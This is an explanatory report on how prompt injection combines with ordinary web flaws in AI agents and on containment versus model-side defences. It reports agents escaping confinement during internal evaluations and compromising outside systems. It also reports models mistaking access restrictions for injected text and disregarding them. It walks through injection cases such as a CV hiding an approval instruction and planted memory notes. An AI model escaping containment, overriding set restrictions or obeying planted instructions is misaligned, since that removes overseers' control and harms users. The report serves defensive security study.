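# How ordinary software flaws combine with AI model weaknesses in deployed agents

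## Agents, ordinary software flaws and prompt injection

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so its output can cause actions such as reading mail, running code or sending requests over a network. People give agents access to their inboxes, files and accounts because agents can do little for them without it. These agents also read web pages, emails and documents that strangers can write. Their security therefore depends on both ordinary flaws and model-level weaknesses. An ordinary flaw is a software bug or misconfiguration that would be a flaw even with no AI present. A model-level weakness is a model's tendency to act on instructions that it should have treated only as content. Attackers can combine the two in an exploit chain, a sequence of two or more flaws in which each makes the next one usable.

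Specialists disagree about where to defend against such chains. A model-side defence trains the model, or filters what it reads, so that it ignores an attacker's instructions. In this debate, "alignment" means only that the model ignores such instructions. A system-side defence puts controls outside the model that work regardless of what it outputs, such as permissions, input checks and sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a program can access.

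The catalogued risks of language-model applications overlap widely with ordinary software weaknesses. OWASP, a community project on web security, lists ten such risks. In *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) matched them with entries in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of software weaknesses that the US non-profit MITRE maintains. They found counterparts for nine of the ten, all except misinformation. The matching is based on resemblance and does not measure how often the two kinds of weakness occur together in real attacks.

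### How an agent works

At each step the model receives a single body of text, called its context, which contains the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the results of earlier steps and any stored notes the software has added. From this the model produces either an answer or a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and the values to pass to it. Ordinary software around the model reads the tool call, runs the tool and adds the result to the context. Then the model runs again. In *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a request to update a file. The agent calls a tool to read the file, generates the new content, and calls another tool to write it.

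An agent's tools may come from its developer or from third parties. Many are packaged as MCP servers, programs that offer tools to a model through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol.

Kim and colleagues point out that in conventional software, programmers largely fix the order of operations in advance. An agent's model can choose the order while the program runs, based on what is in its context. A sentence on a web page can therefore change what an agent does next, whereas a conventional program would only display it. Some agents also keep memory between sessions, so a sentence from Monday can return to the context on Friday, during an unrelated task.

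An agent's tools act with credentials that belong to the user or to the company that runs the agent, because the model has none of its own. The agent can therefore reach whatever its user can reach, or the part of it that the user has given it access to. A mail server cannot distinguish a message the user wanted from one that the agent sent because of a stranger's text.

### Ordinary flaws and two common safeguards

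In several of the flaws below, attacker-influenced text reaches a sink, the component where it takes effect, such as a database, a browser page or a command shell.

Cross-site scripting (XSS) occurs when a site places one visitor's text in a page without neutralising it, and another visitor's browser runs that text as code. In a harmless case, a guestbook entry might play an animation on every later reader's screen. MITRE's *CWE-79* describes the same-origin policy that browsers follow, under which scripts from one website, or "origin", may use only the resources that the browser associates with that site. XSS can do harm because the attacker's script runs inside the victim site's origin, with that site's access.

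SQL injection is the same kind of mistake with a database as the sink. An application pastes user input into a query, and the database treats part of that input as an instruction. A search form that breaks when someone enters the surname O'Brien often has this flaw, because the apostrophe also marks the end of a text value in the query language. In command injection, the sink is the operating system. For example, a server might paste file names into the command it uses to resize pictures. If someone uploads a photograph whose file name contains a second command, such as one that prints the date, the server runs both.

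Server-side request forgery (SSRF) occurs when a server accepts an address from someone else and fetches it without checking the destination. Suppose a public website generates link previews, and a visitor submits the address of the company's internal lunch menu. The visitor can't open the menu from outside the company's network, but the server can, and it returns a preview. MITRE's *CWE-918* recommends using a list of permitted destinations when the developer knows them in advance. Lists of forbidden destinations are weaker because attackers can often bypass them.

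In cross-site request forgery (CSRF), a page on one site causes a user's browser to send a request to another site where the user is already logged in. The browser attaches the login automatically. For example, opening a recipe page could change the language setting on a reader's forum account. The forum should have checked that the request came from its own pages.

An application lacks object-level authorisation when it checks who a user is but not whether a particular record belongs to that user. For example, a library member could change one digit in the address of a loan record and see another member's loans. Security writers also call this flaw an insecure direct object reference, or IDOR.

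A race condition exists when the result of two overlapping operations depends on their timing. Two people can buy the last seat in a theatre if the site checks availability for both before it records either sale. Attackers look for the same gap between a safety check and the action it is supposed to protect.

Two safeguards, content security policies and origin allowlists, come up repeatedly in the exploit chains. A content security policy is a set of rules that a site sends to the browser with a page, stating where the page may load scripts, images and other material from and where it may connect. If a bakery's policy allows pictures only from its own server, the browser will refuse to load any others. An origin allowlist names the origins that a component will exchange messages or data with. A calendar add-on, for example, might accept messages only from the company's calendar site. Either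 safeguard becomes an ordinary flaw when someone writes it too broadly, for instance by admitting every site whose domain name ends in the company's domain name.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, examined eight classes of web attack and concluded that the model usually carries the attacker's influence to a sink that was already unsafe, rather than creating the vulnerability. They cite documented cases for five of the classes but constructed the other three, including CSRF and SSRF, by analogy. The analogy holds in practice for at least SSRF, since MITRE lists a real software framework in which prompt injection led to it.

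### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection means getting a model to follow an attacker's instructions. The attacker can type them to the model (direct prompt injection) or put them in content that the model reads (indirect prompt injection), which requires no access to the agent. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate has hidden an instruction in their CV to approve the application, and the model approves it.

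This works because a language model processes the developer's instructions and the candidate's CV in the same way, continuing the text it has received one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that this makes models inherently confusable.

The harm from prompt injection depends on the system around the model. MITRE's *CWE-1427*, the catalogue entry for prompt injection, describes the consequences as "entirely contextual". The same weakness may produce an offensive sentence in one product, but may let an attacker run programs on the machine if another product sends the model's output to a code interpreter.

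Security engineers called this situation a "confused deputy" long before language models existed. A confused deputy is a program with legitimate access that someone without that access tricks into using it for them. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes the original case, at a company that rented out computer time in the 1970s. A compiler there had permission to write in the directory that held its usage statistics, and the company kept its billing records in the same directory. A user who had no access to those records named the billing file as the destination for the compiler's debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

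Hardy traced the loss to the compiler having authority from two sources, its user and its own special permission, with no way to keep them apart. The code was correct when its programmers wrote it, but became wrong when somebody later added the permission. MITRE's *Unintended Proxy or Intermediary ('Confused Deputy')* more formally describes a program that passes on a request without preserving where it came from, and so appears to be the source.

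Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built a small demonstration, a concert-ticket assistant whose only tool fetched web addresses. The assistant ran on the same machine as an administrative interface that outsiders could not reach, and an attacker could try to get the assistant to reach it for them. Seven models differed substantially in how readily they complied. The tool was deliberately built without address checks, so the experiment shows how the mechanism works and how much the choice of model matters, but not how common such tools are.

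### What a CVE number and a CVSS score measure

Public reports of exploit chains usually come with a CVE number, a CVSS score or both. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number identifies a specific, publicly listed vulnerability, so that everyone can be sure they are discussing the same one. It does not indicate how serious the flaw is or whether anyone has exploited it. It also does not establish that the flaw was an ordinary one, since the vulnerability database page GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* lists 19 numbered vulnerabilities under prompt injection.

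The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a vulnerability from 0 to 10. In *Vulnerability Metrics*, the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) classes scores from 7.0 to 8.9 as high and scores from 9.0 as critical. People generally quote the base score, which covers properties that stay the same in every installation, such as whether the attacker needs an account and how badly the flaw damages the secrecy, correctness or availability of a system. According to the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) from FIRST, the non-profit that owns CVSS, the base score measures severity, and people should not use it alone to assess risk.

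When scoring a vulnerability, analysts are told by FIRST to count only outcomes they are confident an attacker can achieve. If a web server reveals an administrator's password, and the analyst doesn't know of anywhere an outsider could use it, the score should reflect only the loss of the password. An analyst who doesn't know that an XSS bug can reach an agent will likewise leave the agent's access out of the score, which can make it too low. Scores can also be too high, because the NVD assumes the worst and assigns 10.0 when a vendor publishes no details of a vulnerability.

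CVSS handles chains of vulnerabilities poorly because it rates each vulnerability separately. FIRST offers a method for combining them, but only as guidance, not as a formal metric. The analyst takes the ease of exploitation from the first flaw in the chain and the impact from the last. Suppose an attacker needs a local account to exploit a flaw that does great damage. A second flaw does little damage but lets a remote attacker without an account run code once a local user has interacted with it. Chained together, they are rated as a flaw that a remote attacker without an account can use to do great damage. The combined score is higher than either individual score, but analysts see it only if they think to calculate it.

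The source of a score has also become less certain. The US standards institute NIST runs the NVD and used to add its own score to every entry. Submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. Since April 2026, NIST no longer routinely adds its own score when the submitter, often the vendor of the flawed product, has already supplied one (NIST, 2026).

### Four roles and two questions

For the purpose of understanding a chain, the type of an ordinary flaw matters less than what it contributes. An ordinary flaw near an agent can play four roles:

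1. It can give an attacker a way to instruct the agent. A CSRF flaw that lets a stranger's page write a note into the agent's memory does this.
2. It can sit in a tool that the agent calls. One MCP server for managing Amazon cloud accounts had a command injection flaw that text planted in a code repository could reach through the model.
3. It can let data out. An overly broad content security policy may allow a page showing the agent's answer to contact a server that the attacker runs.
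4. It can widen what the agent may do. An access key may open all of a company's projects when the task concerns one.

The same type of flaw can have different roles in an attack. XSS may deliver an attacker's instructions to an agent, or it may be the sink, where a browser runs the model's output as code. Some attack chains contain flaws in several roles.

Two questions then apply to every chain. The model question is whether the chain would have failed if the model had never obeyed injected text. The system question is whether sound controls in the rest of the system would have stopped the chain even if the model had followed every injected instruction. The four roles and both questions are this report's own, and no standards body uses them. The answers are judgements about what would have happened, so they are less certain than the facts of the chain.

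Both questions need a limit to be useful. The model question assumes a perfect model, but David C thinks it quite possible that prompt injection will never disappear entirely. Tests of real models therefore report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model or agent did what the attacker wanted. This rate depends heavily on the attacker. An adaptive attacker studies a defence and adjusts the attack to it, while many tests replay a fixed set of attacks. A red team, people or programs that attack a system with its owner's permission to find its flaws, may do either.

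For the system question, a control is "sound" if engineers already know how to build it and it still lets the agent do its job. The second condition excludes a control that blocks everything, which would stop any chain but make the agent useless. A sound control may be a single input check or a reference monitor, a trusted component that checks every requested action against a policy before the action runs.

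Both answers are yes in the Amazon cloud case, because a model that ignored the planted text would not have passed on the attacker's command, and a server that validated its input would have refused it. They differ in a scenario that Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian constructed, in which a forged request stores a false payment account in an agent's memory. The stored note contains a wrong fact but no instruction for a model to disobey, so the system has to prevent the attack by checking where the request came from. The recruiter's CV is the opposite case. The recruiter set the model to approve candidates, and the hidden line exceeds no permission, so no system control would stop it short of sending every CV to a person.

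## The case for making the surrounding system carry the defence

An operating system restricts which files and devices each program can reach, so a faulty or hostile program can do only limited damage. Proponents of system-level defence would treat an agent's language model the same way. The fullest statement of their position is *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (May 2026), by researchers at Google, Nvidia, three US universities and elsewhere. They argue that "the AI model powering the agent must be treated as an untrusted component" and that the system around it has to enforce the security rules. They accept that a more robust model reduces the burden on the other defences, but they hold that security must not depend on the model alone.

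### The premises

The paper gives two reasons for not trusting the model. The first is that attackers repeatedly evaded the defences researchers built into image-recognition models, and have since done the same with language models without much more effort. The second is that a model authorises an action by interpreting language, which is ambiguous, and it may interpret the same request differently on the next run.

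Calling the model untrusted means making no assumption about how it behaves, rather than assuming it is malicious. The argument therefore covers a model that an attacker has manipulated, one that has made a mistake and one that pursues the wrong goal. The model also counts as a possible attacker of the defences, so any interface it can reach must withstand hostile use, just as the core of an operating system must cope with any request from a hostile program.

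The rules apply at the action boundary, the paper's name for all the interfaces through which an agent can read or change something that needs protection. These include file access, commands, network traffic and changes to stored memory. A user, administrator or developer sets the policy, and nothing the agent reads can make it more permissive. If a model obeys a planted instruction but the system blocks the resulting request, this is not a security violation by the paper's definition. The defence therefore depends on whether a rule permits a particular request, which software can check, rather than on the harder question of whether a text is an attack.

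For that to work, the components that make up the trusted computing base (TCB) have to be correct. These include the operating system, the sandbox, the policy and the reference monitor that checks requests against it. The paper recommends keeping the TCB small and purpose-built, because every extra part is another place for a bug, and keeping language models out of it. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and longer paper by many of the same people, describes a hypothetical monitor that correctly refuses unauthorised requests 99% of the time. An attacker can search for the 1% it allows. The 2025 paper compares this monitor with the processor feature that stops memory marked as data from being run as code, which nobody would want to build on if it only usually worked.

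### Five principles and eleven attacks

The 2026 paper matches five principles from older security work with eleven real attacks on agents. Its table lists at least two principles for each attack.

| Principle | What it requires | Attacks that implicate it |
|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow | Sensitive data never reaches a place the policy rules out, even through a request that looks valid | 11 |
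| Least privilege | Each component has only the permissions its task needs | 6 |
| Complete mediation | The reference monitor checks every request, and nothing can bypass it | 3 |
| TCB tamper resistance | Attackers cannot alter the trusted computing base | 2 |
| Human weak link | The design allows for mistakes by users, administrators and developers | 2 |

Secure information flow's score of eleven out of eleven is less striking than it looks. In the paper, the principle covers both secrets that leave a system and strangers' instructions that enter it, and almost any prompt injection involves one or the other. The counts are also slightly uncertain, since the written descriptions of two of the attacks name principles that the table leaves out.

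The eleven attacks also aren't a representative sample. Ten come from write-ups by a single security researcher, Johann Rehberger, who is one of the paper's authors. They show that long-established principles can describe what went wrong in a varied set of products, but not that known controls would have stopped the attacks. For several attacks, the paper proposes a defence but adds that a reliable version needs a permission policy written for each task, which nobody yet knows how to produce. Such a defence isn't sound in the sense that the system question requires.

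### Why the weakness may last

In December 2025, David C described models as "inherently confusable" and reached a similar conclusion by comparing prompt injection with SQL injection. Developers can fix the cause of SQL injection with parameterised queries, which make the database engine treat user input as a value whatever it contains, so the apostrophe in O'Brien can't be read as part of a command. A language model has no equivalent way to separate instructions from data. Training a model to favour the developer's instructions, marking outside text as data and scanning for attacks all try to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks.

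He therefore advises limiting the impact. Designers should ask what an attacker could do with direct access to every tool the agent has, then constrain those tools with safeguards that contain no language model. He passes on a rule from an online exchange between the software developer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An agent that sorts mail from strangers would then have only the powers its owner would give a stranger. If the remaining risk is too high, he suggests that the job may not suit a language model.

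The argument shows that today's models offer no guarantee, but not how low the rate of successful attacks can go. A low rate might satisfy the owner of a recipe assistant, but it would be less reassuring to a bank, where an attacker can try again many times. David C is also not an entirely independent source, since he thanks Rehberger for discussions.

### Repairing the flaw or containing the model

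People who agree that the system should carry the defence can still mean two different things by it.

One approach is to repair the ordinary software flaw. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests several such repairs for its cases, including stripping dangerous control codes from an agent's output before it reaches a terminal, locking the settings file so that the agent cannot change its own permissions, and restricting a tool that opens network ports to a safe range. These repairs take little work, and a good reviewer might have asked for them even if no AI were involved. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian's conclusion that the sink is usually unsafe to begin with also supports this approach.

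But developers fix flaws one at a time, and they can fix only the ones somebody has found. An agent's output may end up in a terminal, a browser or a text viewer, and different formats are dangerous in each. Some attacks, like the hidden line in the recruiter's CV, involve no ordinary software flaw to fix.

The other school, containment, assumes that the model will at some point obey an attacker, and restricts what can happen when it does. This covers even undiscovered flaws, provided that their effects have to cross the boundary around the model. It also requires much more work from the developer, who must decide in advance what the agent may do and build something to enforce that decision. A careful developer would use both approaches, but most of the research on guarantees concerns containment.

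### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published in 2025, is the best-known design for containment. It builds on Willison's earlier proposal to divide an agent's work between a privileged model and a quarantined one. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Suppose a user asks an agent to find some meeting notes and send a summary to a named colleague.

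1. A planning model receives the request and the descriptions of the tools, but no outside content. It writes a short program that fetches the notes, has them summarised and sends the summary to the colleague.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the notes in a variable, and the planning model never receives their text.
3. The program passes the variable to a quarantined model for summarising. This model has no access to privileged tools. A hidden instruction in the notes might spoil the summary, but it cannot make the quarantined model send anything.
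4. The interpreter records which values each new value came from. Before every tool call it checks them against the security policy, and it stops any call that the policy forbids.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call the main result control-flow integrity. Outside text may affect which branch of the program runs, but it cannot add a step the planning model didn't write. The policy check in step 4 is still necessary because an attacker can affect the data inside a legitimate step. For example, if the plan took the colleague's address from the notes, whoever wrote the notes would choose the recipient.

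### How a label stops data from leaving

The check in step 4 is a form of information-flow control, a technique much older than language models. The software labels each piece of data, passes the label on to everything derived from that data, and checks the label before sending the data anywhere. *SPA* (2026), a paper on agents that keep information between requests, distinguishes confidentiality labels from integrity labels. Confidentiality labels record how sensitive the data is, so that it doesn't reach people without permission to read it. Integrity labels record how far the data can be trusted, so that a stranger's text doesn't influence an important action.

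*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) sets out the rules for labelling data in FIDES, a Microsoft design. If a value z comes from x and y, its label is the join of their labels, ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y). The join is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. For integrity, joining trusted and untrusted gives untrusted. When a confidentiality label is the set of people allowed to read the data, the join is the intersection of the two sets.

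Suppose that Ana is organising a company picnic. She asks her agent to combine two documents into a one-page note and email it to Ben. Ana, Ben and Carla may read the first document, the menu. The second lists the raffle prizes, and since Ben is entering the raffle, only Ana, Carla and Dev may read it. The note comes from both documents, so its label is

{Ana, Ben, Carla} ∩ {Ana, Carla, Dev} = {Ana, Carla}.

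The mail tool's policy requires every recipient to belong to this set. Ben doesn't, so the software blocks the email, though the same note could go to Carla. The software would block the email to Ben whatever the note said and whatever the agent's reason for sending it, even if a stranger's text had suggested it. If the model left out every prize, the note would still keep its label, because the software can't determine which of its inputs a language model actually used.

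*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a more lenient policy, which also permits a message if the agent was in a trusted context when it decided to send it. Ana named Ben herself, so this policy would let the email go out, on the assumption that she meant it. An attacker couldn't exploit this exception with a planted instruction, because an agent that had read the instruction would no longer be in a trusted context.

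FIDES is more flexible than CaMeL. Its planning model works step by step and may open a variable to read the contents. If the contents are untrusted, the whole context becomes untrusted and the system blocks consequential actions from then on. The planner can instead have a quarantined model answer a yes-or-no question about the contents. The answer carries a single bit, which is too little for an instruction, so a policy may accept it.

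Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks with planted instructions. FIDES stopped every attack when they enforced suitable policies. With the policy checks off, practical attacks were possible against every planner they tested, including FIDES, so hiding the text is not enough. The guarantee covers only direct flows of data, so someone who can watch which tools the agent calls may infer a little about what it has read. To prevent this, a stricter system would have to forbid almost any publicly visible action once the agent had read a secret.

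### What containment costs

The recent measurements agree that containment stops nearly all the attacks in the tests. They disagree about how much useful work survives.

The largest loss in completed tasks appears with small models. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) ran AgentDojo on 15 models that anyone can download, 13 of them small. Attacks succeeded in 16.7% of attempts on the undefended agents and in 20 of 13,935 attempts, or 0.14%, with CaMeL. But when there was no attack, the agents completed only 24.9% of their tasks with CaMeL, compared with 59.4% without it. CaMeL also used more than three times as many tokens. Part of the loss in completed tasks reflects the models rather than the design, since many of them struggled to write a working program, which CaMeL requires, and one failed in 68% of its runs.

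CaMeL reduces task completion less for stronger models. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it with five models, including Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, in systems where one agent delegates to others. It reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. On a separate set of industrial maintenance tasks, it lowered task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Most failures occurred because the program was fixed before the agent had read anything. The researchers ran CaMeL without data policies, so these figures don't include any further drop in task completion that policies might cause.

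Their results for the strongest models give less support to relying on the surrounding system. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 1.5% of the time against Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5, so containment could improve little. They warn against reading this as immunity, because the benchmark's attacks are fixed and adaptive attackers in a large competition succeeded against every leading model tested. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) supports the warning. No attack succeeded against any configuration on the original test cases selected for that study, but on newly generated cases 17.5% succeeded against the undefended agent and 2.5% against CaMeL. However, the agent completed only 27.5% of the tasks with CaMeL, while with a filtering defence called PromptArmor it completed 90% and 7.5% of attacks succeeded. Whether lowering the attack success rate by five percentage points justifies completing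 so many fewer tasks depends on what the agent can access.

Kolluri and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, object to how the loss of usefulness from such defences is usually measured. They accept that the defences have reduced task completion by up to 30% on AgentDojo, but those comparisons let the undefended agent act without approval, whereas real products ask the user before anything consequential. So the researchers counted the tasks that an agent finished without asking anyone, and by this measure containment makes an agent more useful. With OpenAI's o3-mini model, an ordinary agent that needed approval for every consequential action completed 24.3% of tasks. FIDES completed 50.1%, because it asked only when it couldn't show that an action complied with the policy. Prudentia, the researchers' own version, also gives the planning model the policies so that it can take them into account,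 and it completed 59.1%.

The designs also differ in price. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports a test on 17 tasks in which agents operated a computer through its screen. The paid models cost $5.40 with CaMeL and $76.07 with FIDES.

Labels can also suffer from label creep, in which restrictions accumulate as data mixes until nearly everything counts as sensitive. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated how labels spread through groups of agents, without running any language model. Fewer steps took place under a sensitive label when agents could communicate directly than when messages passed through intermediaries. Adding agents also helped, but in some layouts the number of connections to monitor grew with the square of the number of agents. No arrangement eliminated label creep, and the paper concludes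 that systems also need declassification, a controlled way to relax a label. *APPA* (2026), whose design relaxes labels only through routes registered in advance, reports that agents completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks, with no successful attack in 1,320 defended runs. Those runs used different tasks from the CaMeL studies, so the percentages are not directly comparable.

### Rules for vague requests

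Containment enforces a policy that somebody has to write. A phone app's developer can list its permissions because the app does a fixed set of things, but an agent receives its task as a sentence. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to post a comment saying the work is done on issue 745, an entry in a software project's task list. The right policy lets the agent only open that page and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the system could clear the agent's context and derive a new policy, which is safe but discards what the agent has learned. Or it could keep the context and work out the new permissions while a stranger's text is still in it. If issue 745 depends on another issue, a helpful agent would also read that one, though the user didn't mention it.

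Xu and colleagues tested the obvious shortcut of having a model write the policy. In one such defence, Progent, the agent's own model writes the permissions and ordinary code enforces them. A total of 676 attacks succeeded, across 14 of the 15 models. The policies were too strict as well as too loose, blocking between 25% and 77% of the changes that the agents tried to make under attack. Larger models didn't write safer policies. Within one family, the attack success rate under Progent rose from 3.0% for the smallest model to 14.2% for the largest. CaMeL also relies on a program that the model writes, but a bad program usually makes the task fail rather than letting an attack through.

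CapLite, the alternative that Xu and colleagues built, does not rely on the model for its policy. Fixed rules separate tools that only read from tools that change something. Code then permits a change only if the user's request states the recipient, amount or other target. No attack succeeded in 13,935 attempts. But the agents completed only 28.1% of tasks when there was no attack, and if the user describes a recipient without naming them, CapLite has to ask who is meant. It also does not protect the wording of messages. Precise rules are therefore possible, at least when the user's request is specific.

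### Approvals that nobody reads

When a policy doesn't settle whether to allow an action, most designs ask the user. Kolluri and colleagues say this is likely to cause confirmation fatigue, in which frequent interruptions lead people to approve actions without careful thought. Information-flow control reduces the number of these requests. On the o3-mini tasks, the ordinary agent needed about 48 approvals, while FIDES needed about 19. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, Prudentia also lets the user endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions.

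One carefully considered approval may well be better than ten careless ones. But it also has greater consequences, because a user who endorses an email with a hidden instruction has authorised whatever follows. The experiments can't show which is better, because the researchers assumed that a person would review and stop any harmful action. They counted approval requests but did not test how people respond to them.

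### Bugs in the container

The containing system is also software and can have flaws of its own. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, also view the model as an untrusted user, and they tested how well four open-source personal agents put that view into practice. They ran 16 attacks, delivered through chat messages or malicious add-ons, and monitored the operating system to see whether each one worked within three tries. All 16 succeeded against OpenClaw, the most popular of the four. Seven of the 12 applicable attacks succeeded against IronClaw, a version rewritten for security. In several cases, a small mistake in a sandbox was enough for an attack to succeed.

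Eleven attacks succeeded against NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw inside a protective wrapper. The five attacks it stopped all concerned sandboxing or network filtering, the layers that the wrapper adds. Neither NemoClaw nor any of the other systems could keep two users' conversations apart inside the agent.

Peters-Gill and colleagues report two gaps in CaMeL. Its interpreter can lose track of some indirect dependencies, so a value keeps a trusted label it should have lost. The second gap arises when one CaMeL agent delegates to another, and it can't be fixed within a single agent. The first agent may include a summary of outside text in its instructions, and the second treats everything in those instructions as coming from its user, so the untrusted text becomes trusted. Their remedy sends instructions and data through separate channels, which reduced the remaining attack success rate from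 0.2% to zero.

A more basic objection is that a sufficiently capable agent will find a way out of any enclosure. During internal evaluations in 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their confinement and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that such failures show that containment was incomplete, not that it can't work. It adds that people can inspect an explicit policy, check it against a specification and tighten it without losing existing protections.

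The reply is partly fair, but it makes the position hard to refute, because after almost any escape someone can point to a principle that the builders did not fully apply. The authors concede that containment is hard to build and validate when it depends on large, general-purpose services. Many deployed agents depend on such services, and for them the small trusted base in the third premise is still a goal.

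## The case for making the model carry the defence

Suppose an agent sorts its user's email and may mark messages as read. A marketing email contains a planted instruction to mark a message about a contract deadline as read. If the agent obeys, its user may miss the deadline. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, used this scenario in a public contest for attacking agents. The planted instruction requires only an action the agent already has permission to take. A label-tracking system such as FIDES could block the action because the agent had read a stranger's text, but it would also block much of the ordinary sorting. A model that correctly inferred what its user wanted would leave the deadline message unread.

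The argument for model-side defence starts from the fact that people want agents to read and act on material they haven't read themselves. A fixed rule can check a recipient, a file name or an amount, but whether an action serves the user often depends on what the user meant. Sometimes the user wants the agent to follow a stranger's instructions, such as the installation steps in a program's manual. CaMeL can't easily follow such steps, because it has to write its plan before it has seen the manual.

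A developer trains a model once, and every product built on it inherits the result. System controls have to be set up again for each product, often by people with little time or experience, and the 16 successful attacks on OpenClaw suggest that this setup can go wrong. In the concert-ticket demonstration, changing only the model made a large difference.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, contains some evidence for this. OpenAI tested agents in simulated workplaces with ambiguous requests and confusing permissions, both with and without a confirmation policy (written instructions on when to ask the user first). The older GPT-5.6 Sol caused unintended outcomes in 18.8% of cases without the policy and 8.0% with it. For GPT-6 Astra, the rates were 3.4% and 3.0%. The newer model therefore did better without the policy than the older one did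 with it. However, these tests mostly concern an agent's own mistakes, so they support the argument about prompt injection only indirectly.

OpenAI comes closest to this position. The card calls alignment, in the wide sense of the word, "the primary lever" against misbehaviour by OpenAI's models, but it also describes a monitoring system that covers all of Astra's tool use outside the company. Anthropic tests its models both with and without extra safeguards. The companies disagree with the advocates of containment mainly about how much of the defence the model can carry.

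### Training on attacks

Developers train models to rank the sources that may instruct them, a ranking OpenAI calls the instruction hierarchy. The developer's standing instructions outrank the user's, and text returned by a tool should not redirect the agent beyond what the user asked for. A model learns the ranking from examples in which a lower source contradicts a higher one and the correct response follows the higher. The model acquires a habit rather than the firm separation of instructions from data that David C found lacking.

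Adversarial training strengthens the habit by including attacks in the training examples. Its value depends on where those attacks come from. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) notes that image-recognition models trained on a fixed collection of attacks failed as soon as somebody tried new ones. Models became meaningfully robust only when training kept searching for new attacks on them as they learned, and then only against the kinds of attack in the search.

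OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attempt to train models to resist prompt injection. OpenAI trained GPT-Red to attack other models and keeps it for internal use. Each practice scenario specifies what the attacker controls, such as a web page banner or the body of an email, and what counts as a successful attack. GPT-Red earns a reward when it causes a valid failure. The defending models earn a reward when they resist the attack and complete their original task, so they gain nothing by refusing everything. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find stronger and more varied attacks. OpenAI used as much computing power for this training as for some of its largest post-training runs, then used GPT-Red to generate training material for GPT-5.6.

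One class of attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. OpenAI found no loss of general ability and no rise in unnecessary refusals. This is the strongest contrast with containment, which made agents finish fewer tasks in most of the published tests.

Training a model to resist planted instructions may also lead it to ignore warnings it should obey. 鲍 reports in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, that when OpenAI tested whether GPT-6 models respect warnings and access restrictions, the models sometimes mistook the restriction for a prompt injection. Access restrictions and planted instructions can both reach the model as text in a tool's output, so a model trained to distrust such text may disregard both.

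### Filters around the model

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and add a classifier that checks its input or output. The classifier is usually a much smaller model trained on examples of harmless text and known attacks. If it flags a text, the software withholds that text and returns a standard refusal.

Classifiers are appealing largely because they are easy to add to an existing product. But they assess a text with little information about the task around it. A note saying that staff must log each rescheduled meeting might be a real company policy or an attacker's invention, and the wording alone doesn't show which. Nasr and colleagues found that many successful attacks contained nothing obviously hostile. A filter strict enough to catch them would also have blocked more legitimate text.

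Filters and training both target instructions, so neither is suited to catching false information like the payment account planted in an agent's memory. Kim and colleagues put such cases in a separate category, "malicious data injection", which also includes harmful software packages.

### What developers have measured

The table shows recent results for prompt injection. OpenAI publishes the share of attacks that a model resists, so the table shows its internal figures subtracted from 100%. The Anthropic figures come from the company's system cards, as VentureBeat and the firm Digital Applied (2026) report them. The figures for GPT-6 Sol and Luna come from 鲍.

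| Model | Setting | Attacker and attempts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | OpenAI's indirect injection tests | GPT-Red, average per attempt | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Coding, tool use and computer use | 1,810 recorded attacks, up to 15 attempts per scenario | 8.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol (October 2026) | OpenAI's indirect injection tests | GPT-Red method | 2.87% |
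| GPT-6 Luna (October 2026) | OpenAI's indirect injection tests | GPT-Red method | 4.20% |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | Coding | Adaptive attacker, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Coding | 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Operating a computer through its screen | One attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% |
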